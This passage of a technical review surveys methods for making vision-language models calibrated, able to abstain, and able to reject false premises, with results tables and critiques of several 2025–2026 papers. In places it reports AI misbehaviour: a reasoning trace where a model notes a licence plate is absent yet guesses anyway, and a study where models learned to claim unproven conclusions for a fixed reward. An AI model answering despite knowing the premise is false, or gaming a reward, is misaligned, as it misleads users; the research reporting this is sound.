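In rollouts with a negative advantage, VL-Calibration also raises the penalty by up to 10% on the words in the description that have the lowest visual certainty and lowers it by up to 10% on those that have the highest.

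The masking step is promising when the evidence is missing from the image. If the model claims the carton says "14 March" when the date faces the wall, covering most of the photo should barely change the probability of "14", so the training target for visual confidence will be low. A smudge that the model confidently misreads as "14 March" is harder to catch, because that reading depends on the image and has low entropy. On 1,500 image descriptions, the certainty score had an AUROC of 0.746 for telling correct descriptions from incorrect ones, as judged by a Gemini model, which is useful but leaves many misreadings undetected.

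The visual rating also isn't a probability. Because the code rescales the scores within each batch, the targets average about 0.5 whether most of the descriptions were right or wrong.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. The table gives averages over their 13 test sets:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
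| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RLCR | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The paper's figures for the untrained models may be unreliable. The ECE figures for the 8B model conflict, as noted earlier, and another table lists the same AUROC, 0.763, for the untrained and fully trained 4B models, which looks like a copying error. The comparison with RLCR is more reliable. VL-Calibration also had lower ECE than RLCR on a different model, InternVL3.5-4B (0.103 versus 0.209).

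Tan and colleagues warn about a calibration weight of 2, but there is no obvious sign that it did harm here. On MathVision, where the 4B model gets fewer than half the problems right, accuracy was 48% with VL-Calibration and 44% with RLCR.

The 4B ablations show which parts of the method matter:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
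| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, plus the adjusted penalties | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for two confidences didn't help until the visual one had its own training target. Using entropy or masking alone for that target then gave most of the reduction in expected calibration error (ECE), though Xiao and colleagues report that either signal alone made training unstable. Masking 20% of the image left ECE at 0.188, worse than RLCR, while masking all of it gave 0.142. Xiao and colleagues repeated the testing five times but don't report repeating the training, so differences of a point or two between versions could be due to chance.

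### The image-removal test

Xiao and colleagues' test with the images removed from DynaMath problems, mentioned earlier for the untrained model, covered three versions of Qwen3-VL-4B. These are their average confidences:

| Version | With images | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| RLCR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

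RLCR lowered the model's confidence on the problems without images, even though its reward has no term for images. VL-Calibration lowered it much further, but also moderately lowered confidence on the problems that kept their images. That moderate drop was probably appropriate, since the model got about 75% of those problems right.

The lack of a plain-RL row, noted earlier, also leaves open how much of RLCR's improvement came from the calibration term.

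A missing image is easy to notice, so a harder version of the test would keep the photo and hide only the detail needed to answer the question.

The averages don't show how a cut-off would perform, either. If a model states 22% confidence every time, its average is 0.22 and a cut-off of 50% would withhold every answer. The average would be the same if the model stated 100% for 22 answers in 100 and zero for the rest, but the cut-off would then let those 22 through. The paper's plots show a broad shift towards low confidence, but the paper doesn't report how often any version declined to answer.

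One of the RLCR figures also conflicts with the main results. An average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 72% on DynaMath would imply an ECE of at least 0.22, but the paper reports 0.165. DynaMath generates new variants of its problems, so the two results may come from different sets of problems.

### Ranking-Aware Calibration

RLCR compares each confidence with a right-or-wrong label. Ranking-Aware Calibration, the method of Cui and colleagues, compares confidences with each other:

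1. The model answers each question eight times with the original image and eight times with a corrupted copy, stating a confidence each time.
2. Within each group, the code pairs every correct rollout with every wrong one. The correct rollout should be at least 5 percentage points more confident, and any shortfall counts as a ranking loss. A right answer at 80% and a wrong one at 90% give a loss of 0.15.
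3. The code also pairs rollouts on the clean image with rollouts on the corrupted one. The clean one should be more confident, by a margin that grows with the severity of the corruption.
4. Both losses become deductions from the usual correctness reward, and GRPO does the rest.

Neither comparison trains confidence to match the success rate. A model that reports 95% confidence when right and 90% when wrong has no ranking loss but is still badly overconfident. When every rollout is wrong, as on the milk question, there are no right-wrong pairs to rank. Only the clean-versus-corrupted comparison could help in that case, and it may not, because the photo of the milk carton may be sharp.

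These are the averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks and all levels of corruption, as accuracy / ECE:

| Model | Plain RL | Corruption loss only | Ranking loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8% / 0.359 | 52.0% / 0.358 | 55.7% / 0.336 | 54.4% / 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% / 0.329 | 50.8% / 0.305 | 54.4% / 0.340 | 58.0% / 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% / 0.330 | 62.0% / 0.305 | 65.6% / 0.340 | 63.4% / 0.284 |

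The two losses together gave the lowest ECE for every model, but it was still close to 0.3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 63% of the time, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92%, the sum of its accuracy and its ECE.

The same sum suggests that the corruption loss didn't make the model less confident when the image got worse, as it was meant to. After training with both losses, the 7B model's accuracy and ECE add up to 0.91 on clean images and 0.92 on severely corrupted ones, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 under plain RL. Training with both losses seems to have lowered confidence by about the same amount on clean and corrupted images.

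Cui and colleagues don't report AUROC, the measure a ranking loss should improve, and they don't compare their method with RLCR. Some of their figures also look odd. For both Qwen models, the ranking loss alone raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points, and ECE and the Brier score by exactly 0.010, on clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images. Separate training runs rarely differ so evenly, so a developer should try to reproduce these results before building on them.

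In ablations that trained with a single fixed level of corruption, the mildest level gave better calibration at every test level than any of the three most severe levels. Accuracy fell to 58.9% when the weight on the corruption loss rose from 0.3 to 0.4.

### Should one reward train both?

Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, the reward for confidence in RLCR also affects how the answer is trained, and vice versa. For example, RLCR reinforces a correct reading of the clock less if the model stated 20% confidence than if it stated 95%, even when the reasoning is word for word the same.

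*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* turns this into a formal objection. It argues that in an overconfident model, the update that makes correct answers more likely also makes confident ones more likely, because the two tend to go together. Better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two goals push the weights in opposite directions. However, the proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, and a rise in accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The objection also concerns only how smoothly training reaches RLCR's optimum. The conflict doesn't change the optimum itself, because the best possible model under that reward is both accurate and calibrated.

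The paper's remedy, DCPO, rewards the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer get the ordinary outcome reward. The confidence score that follows gets a penalty equal to its absolute difference from a target that combines the rollout's own correctness with its group's accuracy. GRPO standardizes the two rewards separately and applies each resulting advantage only to the tokens in the corresponding part of the response.

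The main test used a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, on five sets of competition mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from answer probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

According to the paper, RLCR lowers accuracy. It scored 4 points lower than GRPO without a stated confidence, but less than 1 point lower than GRPO with one. Much of the apparent loss may come from asking the model to state a confidence at all, although DCPO also asks for one and didn't show that loss. The losses were largest on the hardest tests.

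Other studies find a smaller loss of accuracy, or none. Damani and colleagues report none with RLCR, either on questions like the training data or on different ones. Xiao and colleagues found that RLCR was the most accurate of their baselines, which included plain RL. Xie and colleagues' medical VLMs lost 2 to 3 points on SLAKE. A developer can plan for a loss of a few points, though it may be smaller.

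DCPO's reward doesn't make the true probability the best confidence to state because, as Tan and colleagues point out, the absolute gap between stated confidence and its target isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the target weights individual and group correctness equally, and the model is right 60% of the time but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The target is then 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. Stating the more common target, 80%, minimizes the average absolute gap. At 40% accuracy, the best confidence to state is 20%. These errors don't affect decisions made with a 50% cut-off, but they would mislead a user who took the 80% literally.

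### Reading confidence from a frozen model

Xie and colleagues separate the two jobs completely. Their method, DualRead, leaves a GRPO-trained VLM exactly as it is and trains small classifiers on its hidden states, the activations inside the network:

1. The model answers the question in its normal way.
2. A second pass runs the image, question and finished response back through the model and records the activations in its last layer.
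3. A small neural network looks at the activations from just before the first word of the response and predicts whether the model will get this question right.
4. A linear classifier makes a similar prediction from the activations at the end of the answer. Another corrects it by comparing the answer with the parts of the image whose activations most resemble it.
5. DualRead rescales the before and after predictions to improve their calibration and averages them in log-odds.

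The classifiers learned from SLAKE training questions, each labeled by whether the VLM answered it correctly. The VLM's weights don't change, so its answers and accuracy stay the same.

The table compares the methods with Qwen3-VL-2B as the base model, on SLAKE and on six other medical datasets not used to train any of the methods. SAPLMA is a simpler classifier from 2023 that reads a single middle layer.

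| Method | SLAKE accuracy | SLAKE AUROC | SLAKE ECE | Other sets accuracy | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 49% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 61% | 0.82 | 0.15 | 49% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DCPO | 64% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 49% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| VL-Calibration | 59% | 0.76 | 0.18 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA | 64% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 49% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
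| DualRead | 64% | 0.95 | 0.03 | 49% | 0.67 | 0.22 |

On SLAKE, the two classifiers were far better than any trained confidence score. After plain GRPO, the model's stated confidence was almost useless, but its activations still separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well.

Most of that advantage disappeared on the other datasets, where SAPLMA did better than the more elaborate DualRead. With the larger MedGemma 1.5 4B, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.69, VL-Calibration's was 0.66 and DualRead's was 0.65, so reading activations didn't clearly beat training the confidence. A simple classifier like SAPLMA is probably the better first attempt for a model that will be used on unfamiliar images.

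Earlier results for this kind of classifier were less favourable. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR beat classifiers trained to score finished answers, and a classifier in the DCPO paper reached an AUROC of only 0.575. However, the DCPO classifier used statistics about the generated words rather than the model's activations.

On Xie and colleagues' image-swap test, where a constant confidence scores 0.5, VL-Calibration scored only 0.55 with Qwen on SLAKE, and RLCR and DCPO did no better. DualRead scored 0.78, and about 0.62 on other datasets. A model's confidence can evidently fall sharply when the image is removed but not when the model misreads the image. The test used a different setup, with a smaller model that wrote short answers about medical scans, but the result is a good reason not to rely on image removal alone.

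DualRead needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with commercial models behind an API. Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree works without that access. On VQA-RAD, one of the unfamiliar datasets, agreement among eight samples gave an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen, compared with 0.73 for DualRead. However, sampling takes eight extra generations, while DualRead takes one extra pass.

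These classifiers were trained to predict errors only on questions with answers. Wagner's text-only results suggest that detecting unanswerable questions is a different task, so a high AUROC on SLAKE is weak evidence that a classifier would work on the milk carton question. An obvious next step is to add unanswerable questions to the training data and label every answer to them as wrong. Retraining a small classifier takes little compute, but the new questions need the same check for giveaways as a test set.

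## Training models to reject false premises

Suppose someone with the kitchen photo asks whether the teapot is to the left or the right of the mugs, but the photo shows only a red kettle and no teapot. "I can't tell" would be a poor reply, because the photo shows everything the model needs. A good reply corrects the question and can still help: "That's a kettle, and it's to the left of the mugs." Abstaining on the milk's expiry date requires a model to notice that it can't find the date, while rejecting the teapot question requires it to check whether there is a teapot, which the user didn't ask.

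Correcting a question is different from declining to answer it. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured only correction in *FPCO-Dialog*. They asked 20 VLMs ten questions about each of 1,080 images, and from the fourth question on they misdescribed the object, for example by calling a train a bus. On average, the models corrected 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes such as colours, and 15% of wrong locations. When the description was accurate, they wrongly corrected it about 1% of the time. Ignoring a wrong location is often harmless. If a photo shows a single grey bicycle and the user calls it "the grey bicycle on the right", a direct answer about its handlebars is still useful.

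Models often accept false premises that they are able to detect. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Ungroundable*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B 150 questions with false premises. It rejected 68 of them while answering. When they told it not to answer, and only to name anything the question wrongly assumed was in the image, it caught 138. This check raised a false alarm on about 4% of valid questions from the same set, so a general tendency to object doesn't explain the increase.

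Ordinary training data may teach models to accept a question's premise without checking it. Shen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Describe, Don't Ask* that every question in one popular training set asks about an object that is in the image. They argue that this conditions a model to accept whatever a question assumes, but their evidence is a handful of examples. Models trained on those questions described a bicycle where the photo showed a scooter, while a model trained to describe image regions corrected the question. The training was a form of distillation, not RL, but most reasoning RL also uses questions with valid premises.

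### How a newspaper becomes a magazine

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench* (for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination"), study the teapot kind of error, in which a question names an absent object that resembles a real one. For each of 258 photos, they had a VLM, Qwen3.5-Plus, pick a clearly visible object and a lookalike that was absent. Each photo has four questions, for a total of 1,032. For a photo of a person on a bench with a newspaper, the questions would look like those below. The figures are average accuracy, and on the last two questions a model is right if it rejects the premise.

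| Question | Ten models, no reasoning | Five of them, no reasoning | The same five, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 76.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | 71.9% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 45.2% | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning slightly improved scores when the question was whether the magazine was there, but lowered them by 21 points when the question presupposed that it was. All five models did worse with reasoning on the presupposing question, and Qwen3.5-Plus dropped the most, from 74.8% to 36.8%.

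One of Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning traces shows how this happens. The question was whether the magazine was mainly in the upper or the lower half.

1. The model finds a person holding a large folded paper and writes that it looks like "a newspaper or a large magazine". At this point the match is uncertain.
2. It then locates "the magazine/newspaper" on the person's lap. The doubt survives only as a slash.
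3. It writes that "the magazine" is clearly resting on the person's thighs. The word "clearly" is about the position, which is indeed clear, but the sentence now treats the object's identity as settled too.
4. It answers that the magazine is mainly in the lower half.

The model never checks whether the object is a magazine. Each step adds true details about the newspaper, and those details make the premise that it is a magazine look better supported than it is.

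In a second trace, the model fails differently, by noticing the false premise and guessing anyway. Asked whether a licence plate is to the left or the right of a street sign, it concludes that there is no licence plate, then writes, "But I have to answer the question." It considers which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answers "right". One would expect this behaviour from training that never rewards correcting a false premise.

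The first kind of failure seems to be more common. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on lookalike premises, the same model had correctly said the lookalike was absent from the photo when asked directly. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning in those cases, and the most common fault was using the real object as evidence for the absent one. Raising two models' reasoning effort from minimal to high brought no steady improvement.

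*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested a similar mechanism in ten reasoning models, using visual questions they had already answered correctly. When the experimenters started each model's reasoning with a false statement about the image, the models adopted the false claim 46% of the time on one dataset of photo questions, even though the image was still available. With a neutral opening sentence, accuracy stayed at about 94 to 96%. A model that has written "magazine" may therefore rely on that word more than on the photo, although in this test the false statements came from the experimenters rather than the models.

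PVFH-Bench scores depend partly on how the judge grades replies that correct the question but still give a position. Seed-2.0-Lite often replied this way, so its score on lookalike premises fell from 68.6% to 54.3% under a second judge. Some of those replies resemble the good answer about the kettle, while others give a position for a hypothetical object. Wang and colleagues regraded only the runs without reasoning, so the estimate of the reasoning penalty relies on the first judge's grades. People agreed with the first judge on 46 of 50 sampled replies to lookalike premises.

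Reasoning can also help models reject false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), which covers text models, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on false claims from 36.5% to 55.2% at the highest level of presupposition. In *GroundingME*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to locate objects from long descriptions, some with one wrong detail. Most models never rejected a wrong description with thinking off but rejected some with it on. Thinking might help here because a long description gives the model several details to compare with the image, whereas "the magazine" gives it only one word to check.

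These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning RL. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen3-VL models are separate checkpoints that may differ in more than RL. The other three models use the same weights with and without reasoning, so any effect of RL on the weights is present in both conditions.

### JBA-GRPO

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, train a VLM to check premises, using a dataset called JBA that an automated pipeline generates. On the kitchen photo, the pipeline would work roughly like this:

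1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B looks for a fact of a chosen type. If the type is number, it might find that there are three mugs. If it finds nothing suitable, the pipeline tries another type or image.
2. The same model writes a short caption around that fact: "Three mugs stand next to a red kettle."
3. A text model, Qwen3-32B, swaps in a false fact and writes a question that mentions it in passing: "What colour is the kettle next to the five mugs?"
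4. For a valid question, it keeps the true fact: "What colour is the kettle next to the three mugs?"

The pipeline can also generate training examples whose answers point out the error. The premises fall into 13 types on three levels. The last two columns give the paper's main metric, False Premise Coverage, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after training.

| Level | Premise types | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
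| Perceptual | Existence, visual attributes, number, state, text, symbols | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Cognitive | Spatial relations, interactions, part–whole relations, emotions, scene | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| Reasoning | Logical relations, commonsense knowledge | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| All | | 75.9 | 79.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning on one part of the dataset first taught the model to analyse the premise between thinking tags before answering. Li and colleagues then trained it on another part with GRPO, using three rewards, and call this stage JBA-GRPO. Two of the rewards are for following the format and answering correctly. For the third, a language model judges whether the reasoning is coherent, relevant and consistent with the final answer, and penalises flawed reasoning. This third reward is suited to catching contradictions like the one in the licence plate trace. The magazine trace is coherent, so the answer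 reward would have to catch its error.

Li and colleagues describe coverage as the share of all questions on which the model correctly identifies a false premise. Their figures fit a different reading, which is plain accuracy at telling true premises from false ones on a set with equal numbers of each. A model that rejected every premise would then score 50. On this reading, the published coverage and precision imply these rates:

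| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | False premises rejected | Valid premises wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 12% |
| After training | 70% | 11% |

The model therefore missed about a sixth fewer false premises after training, and it did not object more often to valid questions. This is a modest improvement for a model trained on data from the same pipeline as the test.

The paper credits the gain to structured reasoning and RL, but its experiments don't separate their effects. It compares the finished model with the original and with other models that didn't receive this training. It reports no result for the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, though testing it would have taken almost no extra work. That stage could therefore account for the entire 3.6-point gain, and RL could even have lowered the score. The paper also has no run with plain GRPO, so the value of the reasoning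 reward is unknown.

Another doubt is that the facts were extracted by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model from the same family as the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. If the larger model miscounts four mugs as three, the dataset labels "three mugs" as a true premise, and the smaller model may get credit for making the same mistake. Fine-tuning could also teach the smaller model to describe images the way the larger one does. The wording of the questions may also reveal which premises are false, since false facts invented by a language model are likely to be odder than real ones. A classifier given only the question, like the one He and Chen used on abstention benchmarks, would show how much of the 79.5 a model could reach without looking at the image. The paper doesn't report this check or any results on other researchers' false-premise questions.

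### RC-GRPO and absent objects

Visual grounding makes the same problem easier to score. The model gets a description, such as "the red kettle behind the mugs", and has to draw a box around the object or say that there is none. Models trained only to find objects do badly at this. Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2023) observed in *See, Say, and Segment* that fine-tuning a VLM to outline objects damaged its ability to tell whether they were present. The usual reward has the same bias as the outcome rewards described earlier, because a random box occasionally earns reward by landing on the target, while answering "none" never earns any.

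Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, change GRPO to address this. Their method, RC-GRPO (refusal-calibrated GRPO), starts with this reward:

| Response | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Box that overlaps the correct one well | 1 | – |
| Any other box | 0 | 0 |
| "There are none" | −1 | 1 |

A box overlaps well if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The −1 discourages over-abstention because even a bad box scores higher than a false "none".

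In RC-GRPO, if none of the eight rollouts on an absent object outputs "none", the training code forces one to do so. That rollout then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as the lone correct reading of the clock. RC-GRPO also halves all advantages on absent objects, because outputting "none" is much easier to learn than drawing an accurate box.

In a second stage, the model is also rewarded for explaining why it answered "none". Most descriptions that match nothing in the image were made by altering a true one, for example by changing "in front of" to "behind". A correct "none" now earns a reward of 0.2, plus 0.5 if the explanation contains the wrong phrase and 0.3 if it contains the original one. A model could exploit this string match with a fixed template, so Yang and colleagues had people rate 200 refusals for faithfulness to the image. The explanations averaged 3.7 out of 5, compared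 with 2.9 after supervised fine-tuning.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 examples from the FineCops-Ref dataset, half of which refer to objects absent from the image, and compared several methods on the dataset's test set. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The paper's overall score counts present objects three times as heavily as absent ones, while the last column weights them equally.

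| Training | Present: correct box | Absent: says none | Overall, 3:1 | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 39% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 63% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 47.7% | 89.7% | 58.2% | 69% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64.3% | 68% |
| Plain GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 68% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 65% |

The supervised model rejected nearly every absent object but lost more than half of its ability to find present ones. RC-GRPO kept most of that ability but rejected far fewer absent objects than plain GRPO. Which of the two is better depends on the mix of requests, although Yang and colleagues call a model with a higher overall score strictly superior. By these figures, plain GRPO does better once more than about 40% of descriptions refer to something absent. Most users ask about things that are there, so RC-GRPO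 is probably the better choice for them.

Plain GRPO reached 80% even though its reward depends only on the final answer. The model learned to reject absent objects because the training set included questions about them and the answer key accepted "none". At least for this task, the main fault of ordinary reasoning RL seems to be that its training data lacks such examples.

It also casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. Yang and colleagues say that plain GRPO stalls because the model hardly ever says "none", which makes forced rejections essential. But a model that says "none" 5.3% of the time does so at least once in about 35% of groups of eight. Removing the forced rejections from the first stage lowered each accuracy by only about a point. The halved advantages mattered much more:

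| Multiplier on absent objects | Present: correct box | Absent: says none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.8 | 62.7% | 70.8% |
| 1 (no reduction) | 60.9% | 74.5% |

Adjusting the multiplier reduces one of the two errors but increases the other. A developer who tries RC-GRPO should probably tune the multiplier first and treat the forced rejections as a safeguard for models that never output "none".

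The methods differ most on gRefCOCO, a dataset the models weren't trained on. The supervised model rejected only 12.8% of absent objects there, compared with 95.4% on FineCops-Ref. It had apparently learned to recognize something about FineCops-Ref's altered descriptions rather than to compare a description with the image. The RC-GRPO model rejected 62% to 72% on gRefCOCO's three test splits, compared with 3% to 6% for the untrained model. The paper gives no gRefCOCO figure for plain GRPO, so the better transfer could come from RL in general rather than RC-GRPO's additions.

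The drop in correct boxes also varies by model. RC-GRPO raised MiniCPM-V-4.6's rejection rate from 1.0% to 53.8%, but its share of correct boxes fell by 9 points, compared with 4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-4B rejected 58.3% of FineCops-Ref's absent objects without extra training, and RC-GRPO raised this to 71.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores barely changed on three general benchmarks, including the POPE test of object hallucination.

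### What to check after training

Every false-premise question should have a twin with a true premise, and a model should get credit only if it answers both correctly. A model card on FriendliAI's model-hosting site describes Qwen3-VL-8B after plain GRPO on 85,000 such twins, with a reward for accuracy only. On questions about absent objects, its accuracy rose from 54% to 92%, but it got both twins right only 55% of the time. Across all types of premise, paired accuracy rose from 11% to 44%, and most of the remaining failures were wrong answers to the valid twin. A model that denied every premise would get 75% of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. The results come from a single training run and a test built by the same pipeline as the training data, so they are better evidence for the scoring method than for the model.

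JBA tests the same 13 types of premise it trains on. A developer could test a model on an unseen type by leaving one, such as spatial relations, out of training. Relations are a good choice because they seem to be hard. On the model card's most complex relational questions, the trained model got both twins right only 14% of the time. The supervised model's collapse on gRefCOCO shows that testing on data from another source also matters, even when the task is the same.

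**Accuracy on valid questions.** Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions from users contain a false premise. A model with the rates implied for JBA would reject about 7 of those and about 110 of the 990 valid ones, so roughly 94% of its rejections would be wrong. A test set with equal numbers of true and false premises hides this problem. Development data can also understate the rate of false alarms. The premise check that Ishraq and colleagues built raised false alarms on 4% of valid questions in their development set, but on 13% in VistaQA, their target benchmark. For text models, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak premise checking degrades performance on general questions.

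Asking "Is there a teapot in the photo?" separately helps locate the source of the error, much as He and Chen's judgment mode does for missing evidence. If the model answers yes, it has mistaken the kettle for a teapot, and training it to question premises probably won't help.

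## Teaching abstention without RL

If a VLM's activations already encode that the milk's expiry date is out of view, a developer may not need RL to teach the model to abstain. Fine-tuning on written examples of abstention, or even a better prompt, might be enough.

### What a probe can and can't show

He and Chen looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using VAD-R, their benchmark of unedited photos:

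1. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model would reply.
2. They averaged the activations for answerable and unanswerable training questions separately. The line from one average to the other is the "answerability direction".
3. They scored new questions by how far along that direction their activations fell.

The researchers looked for a direction twice, once with the plain question and once with the prompt that asks whether a viewer could reliably answer it. At layer 31, the direction found with the second prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the model had received only the plain question. The same test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 0.94 at its best layer. Yet with the plain question, the two models abstained on only 13.3% and 18.5% of the unanswerable test questions.

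This suggests that the models detect when evidence is missing but fail to reflect this in their replies. If so, a small amount of training might be enough, since it wouldn't have to improve the models' vision.

A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the label from the activations. About half of VAD-R's unanswerable questions concern something too small or too low in resolution. A model's activations probably encode object size for many purposes, so a probe could predict the label from size even if the model never determines whether the question is answerable. Poor transfer to other datasets is a sign of this problem. LVLM-LP, a classifier that uses the scores the 3B model gives to each possible first word of its reply, had an AUROC of 0.91 on VAD-R but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.56 on UNK-VQA.

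Even a genuine signal may not affect the model's answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows this in 3-billion-parameter text models. The models had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, and they received a fixed reward for claiming that it did, even without a proof. Some models learned to make the claim almost every time. In ten of these, a linear probe fitted before RL still separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

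To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the replies change. He and Chen did something close to this while fine-tuning the 3B model. They pushed each question's position along the answerability direction toward the position it had when the prompt asked for a judgment. The model's accuracy at choosing between answering and abstaining rose only from 76.7% to 77.3%. This may be weak evidence about whether the signal matters, since the positions under the two prompts already separated the questions almost equally well. Switching prompts also moved the average activation about nine times as far in other directions as along this one, so whatever makes a model judge a question instead of answering it seems to lie mostly outside the answerability direction.

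### Rep2Act

He and Chen's method, Rep2Act (for "representation to action"), makes the model commit to a decision before it reasons. The first thing it outputs is a token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. For the milk question it should output U, explain that the date faces the wall, and then say that it can't read the date. Training combines four objectives:

- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate written responses that start with the correct token.
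- A small classifier learns to predict A or U from the activations in the later layers.
- A margin loss pushes the score of the correct token at least one unit above the score of the other.
- A contrastive loss makes the reference reasoning and answer more likely after the correct token than after the wrong one. This discourages the model from outputting U and then naming a date anyway.

When the trained model receives a question, the system combines the classifier's probability with the model's own probability for each token, inserts the token with the highest combined score and lets the model continue. The training set had 1,226 questions from VAD-R, 1,703 answerable questions from a science dataset and 1,703 unanswerable ones from VizWiz.

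On VAD-R, the 3B model's accuracy at choosing whether to answer rose from 56.7% to 86.3%, and the 7B model's from 59.3% to 88.7%. The margin and contrastive losses both helped. The 3B model reached 73.0% with neither loss and about 78% with only one of them.

The trained 3B model abstained on 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 13.3% of the answerable ones, all of which the untrained model had attempted. He and Chen say that Rep2Act doesn't cause excessive refusal. Their best evidence is that scores on three ordinary visual question-answering tests, where an abstention would normally count as an error, changed by at most 0.64 points. Over-abstention may therefore be limited to hard questions like the ones in VAD-R.

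Prompting alone can achieve much of the gain. When asked only whether a question was answerable, the untrained 7B model was right 83.4% of the time, about 5 points below Rep2Act. The 3B model was right 74.7% of the time, about 12 points below. Qwen3.6-27B reached 91.3% with the same approach and no extra training. A developer could ask for this judgment first and request an answer only after a "yes", which would add one short call.

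Another shortcut is to keep the VLM frozen and use a classifier to decide whether to abstain. When the classifier labels a question unanswerable, LVLM-LP starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and has the VLM finish the sentence. With the 3B model, LVLM-LP chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.3% of the time, but its full reply was correct only 26% of the time, compared with 30% for the untrained model. The forced opening doesn't help the model find the real reason, so a user who asks about the milk might wrongly be told that there is no milk in the photo.

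Rep2Act's gains shrank on test sets that it didn't train on:

| Test set | Untrained 3B model | Rep2Act 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 56.7% | 86.3% |
| TUBench | 53.3% | 56.8% |
| UNK-VQA | 50.6% | 55.4% |

The figures don't support the paper's claim that Rep2Act generalizes effectively. A model that abstained on every question would be right on 53.8% of UNK-VQA. The other methods in the comparison did no better, so these sets may be unusually hard or badly labelled.

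With TUBench's own prompts, which ask the model to identify unanswerable questions, average accuracy rose from 59.2% to 64.9%. The largest gain was on tables, from 55.3% to 71.8%, where obscured cells make it clear that a question can't be answered. On the photo questions, which most resemble the training data, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. The paper points out that Rep2Act's average F1 was higher than GPT-4o's, 53.3% to 52.2%, but GPT-4o was more accurate at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

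### Fine-tuning on refusals

In October 2026, Suresh and colleagues compared four simpler methods on MoHoBench, whose questions are all unanswerable: SFT, DPO, SimPO, and ORPO. SimPO resembles DPO but needs no frozen reference copy of the model, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT. Each method used the same 10,000 training examples.

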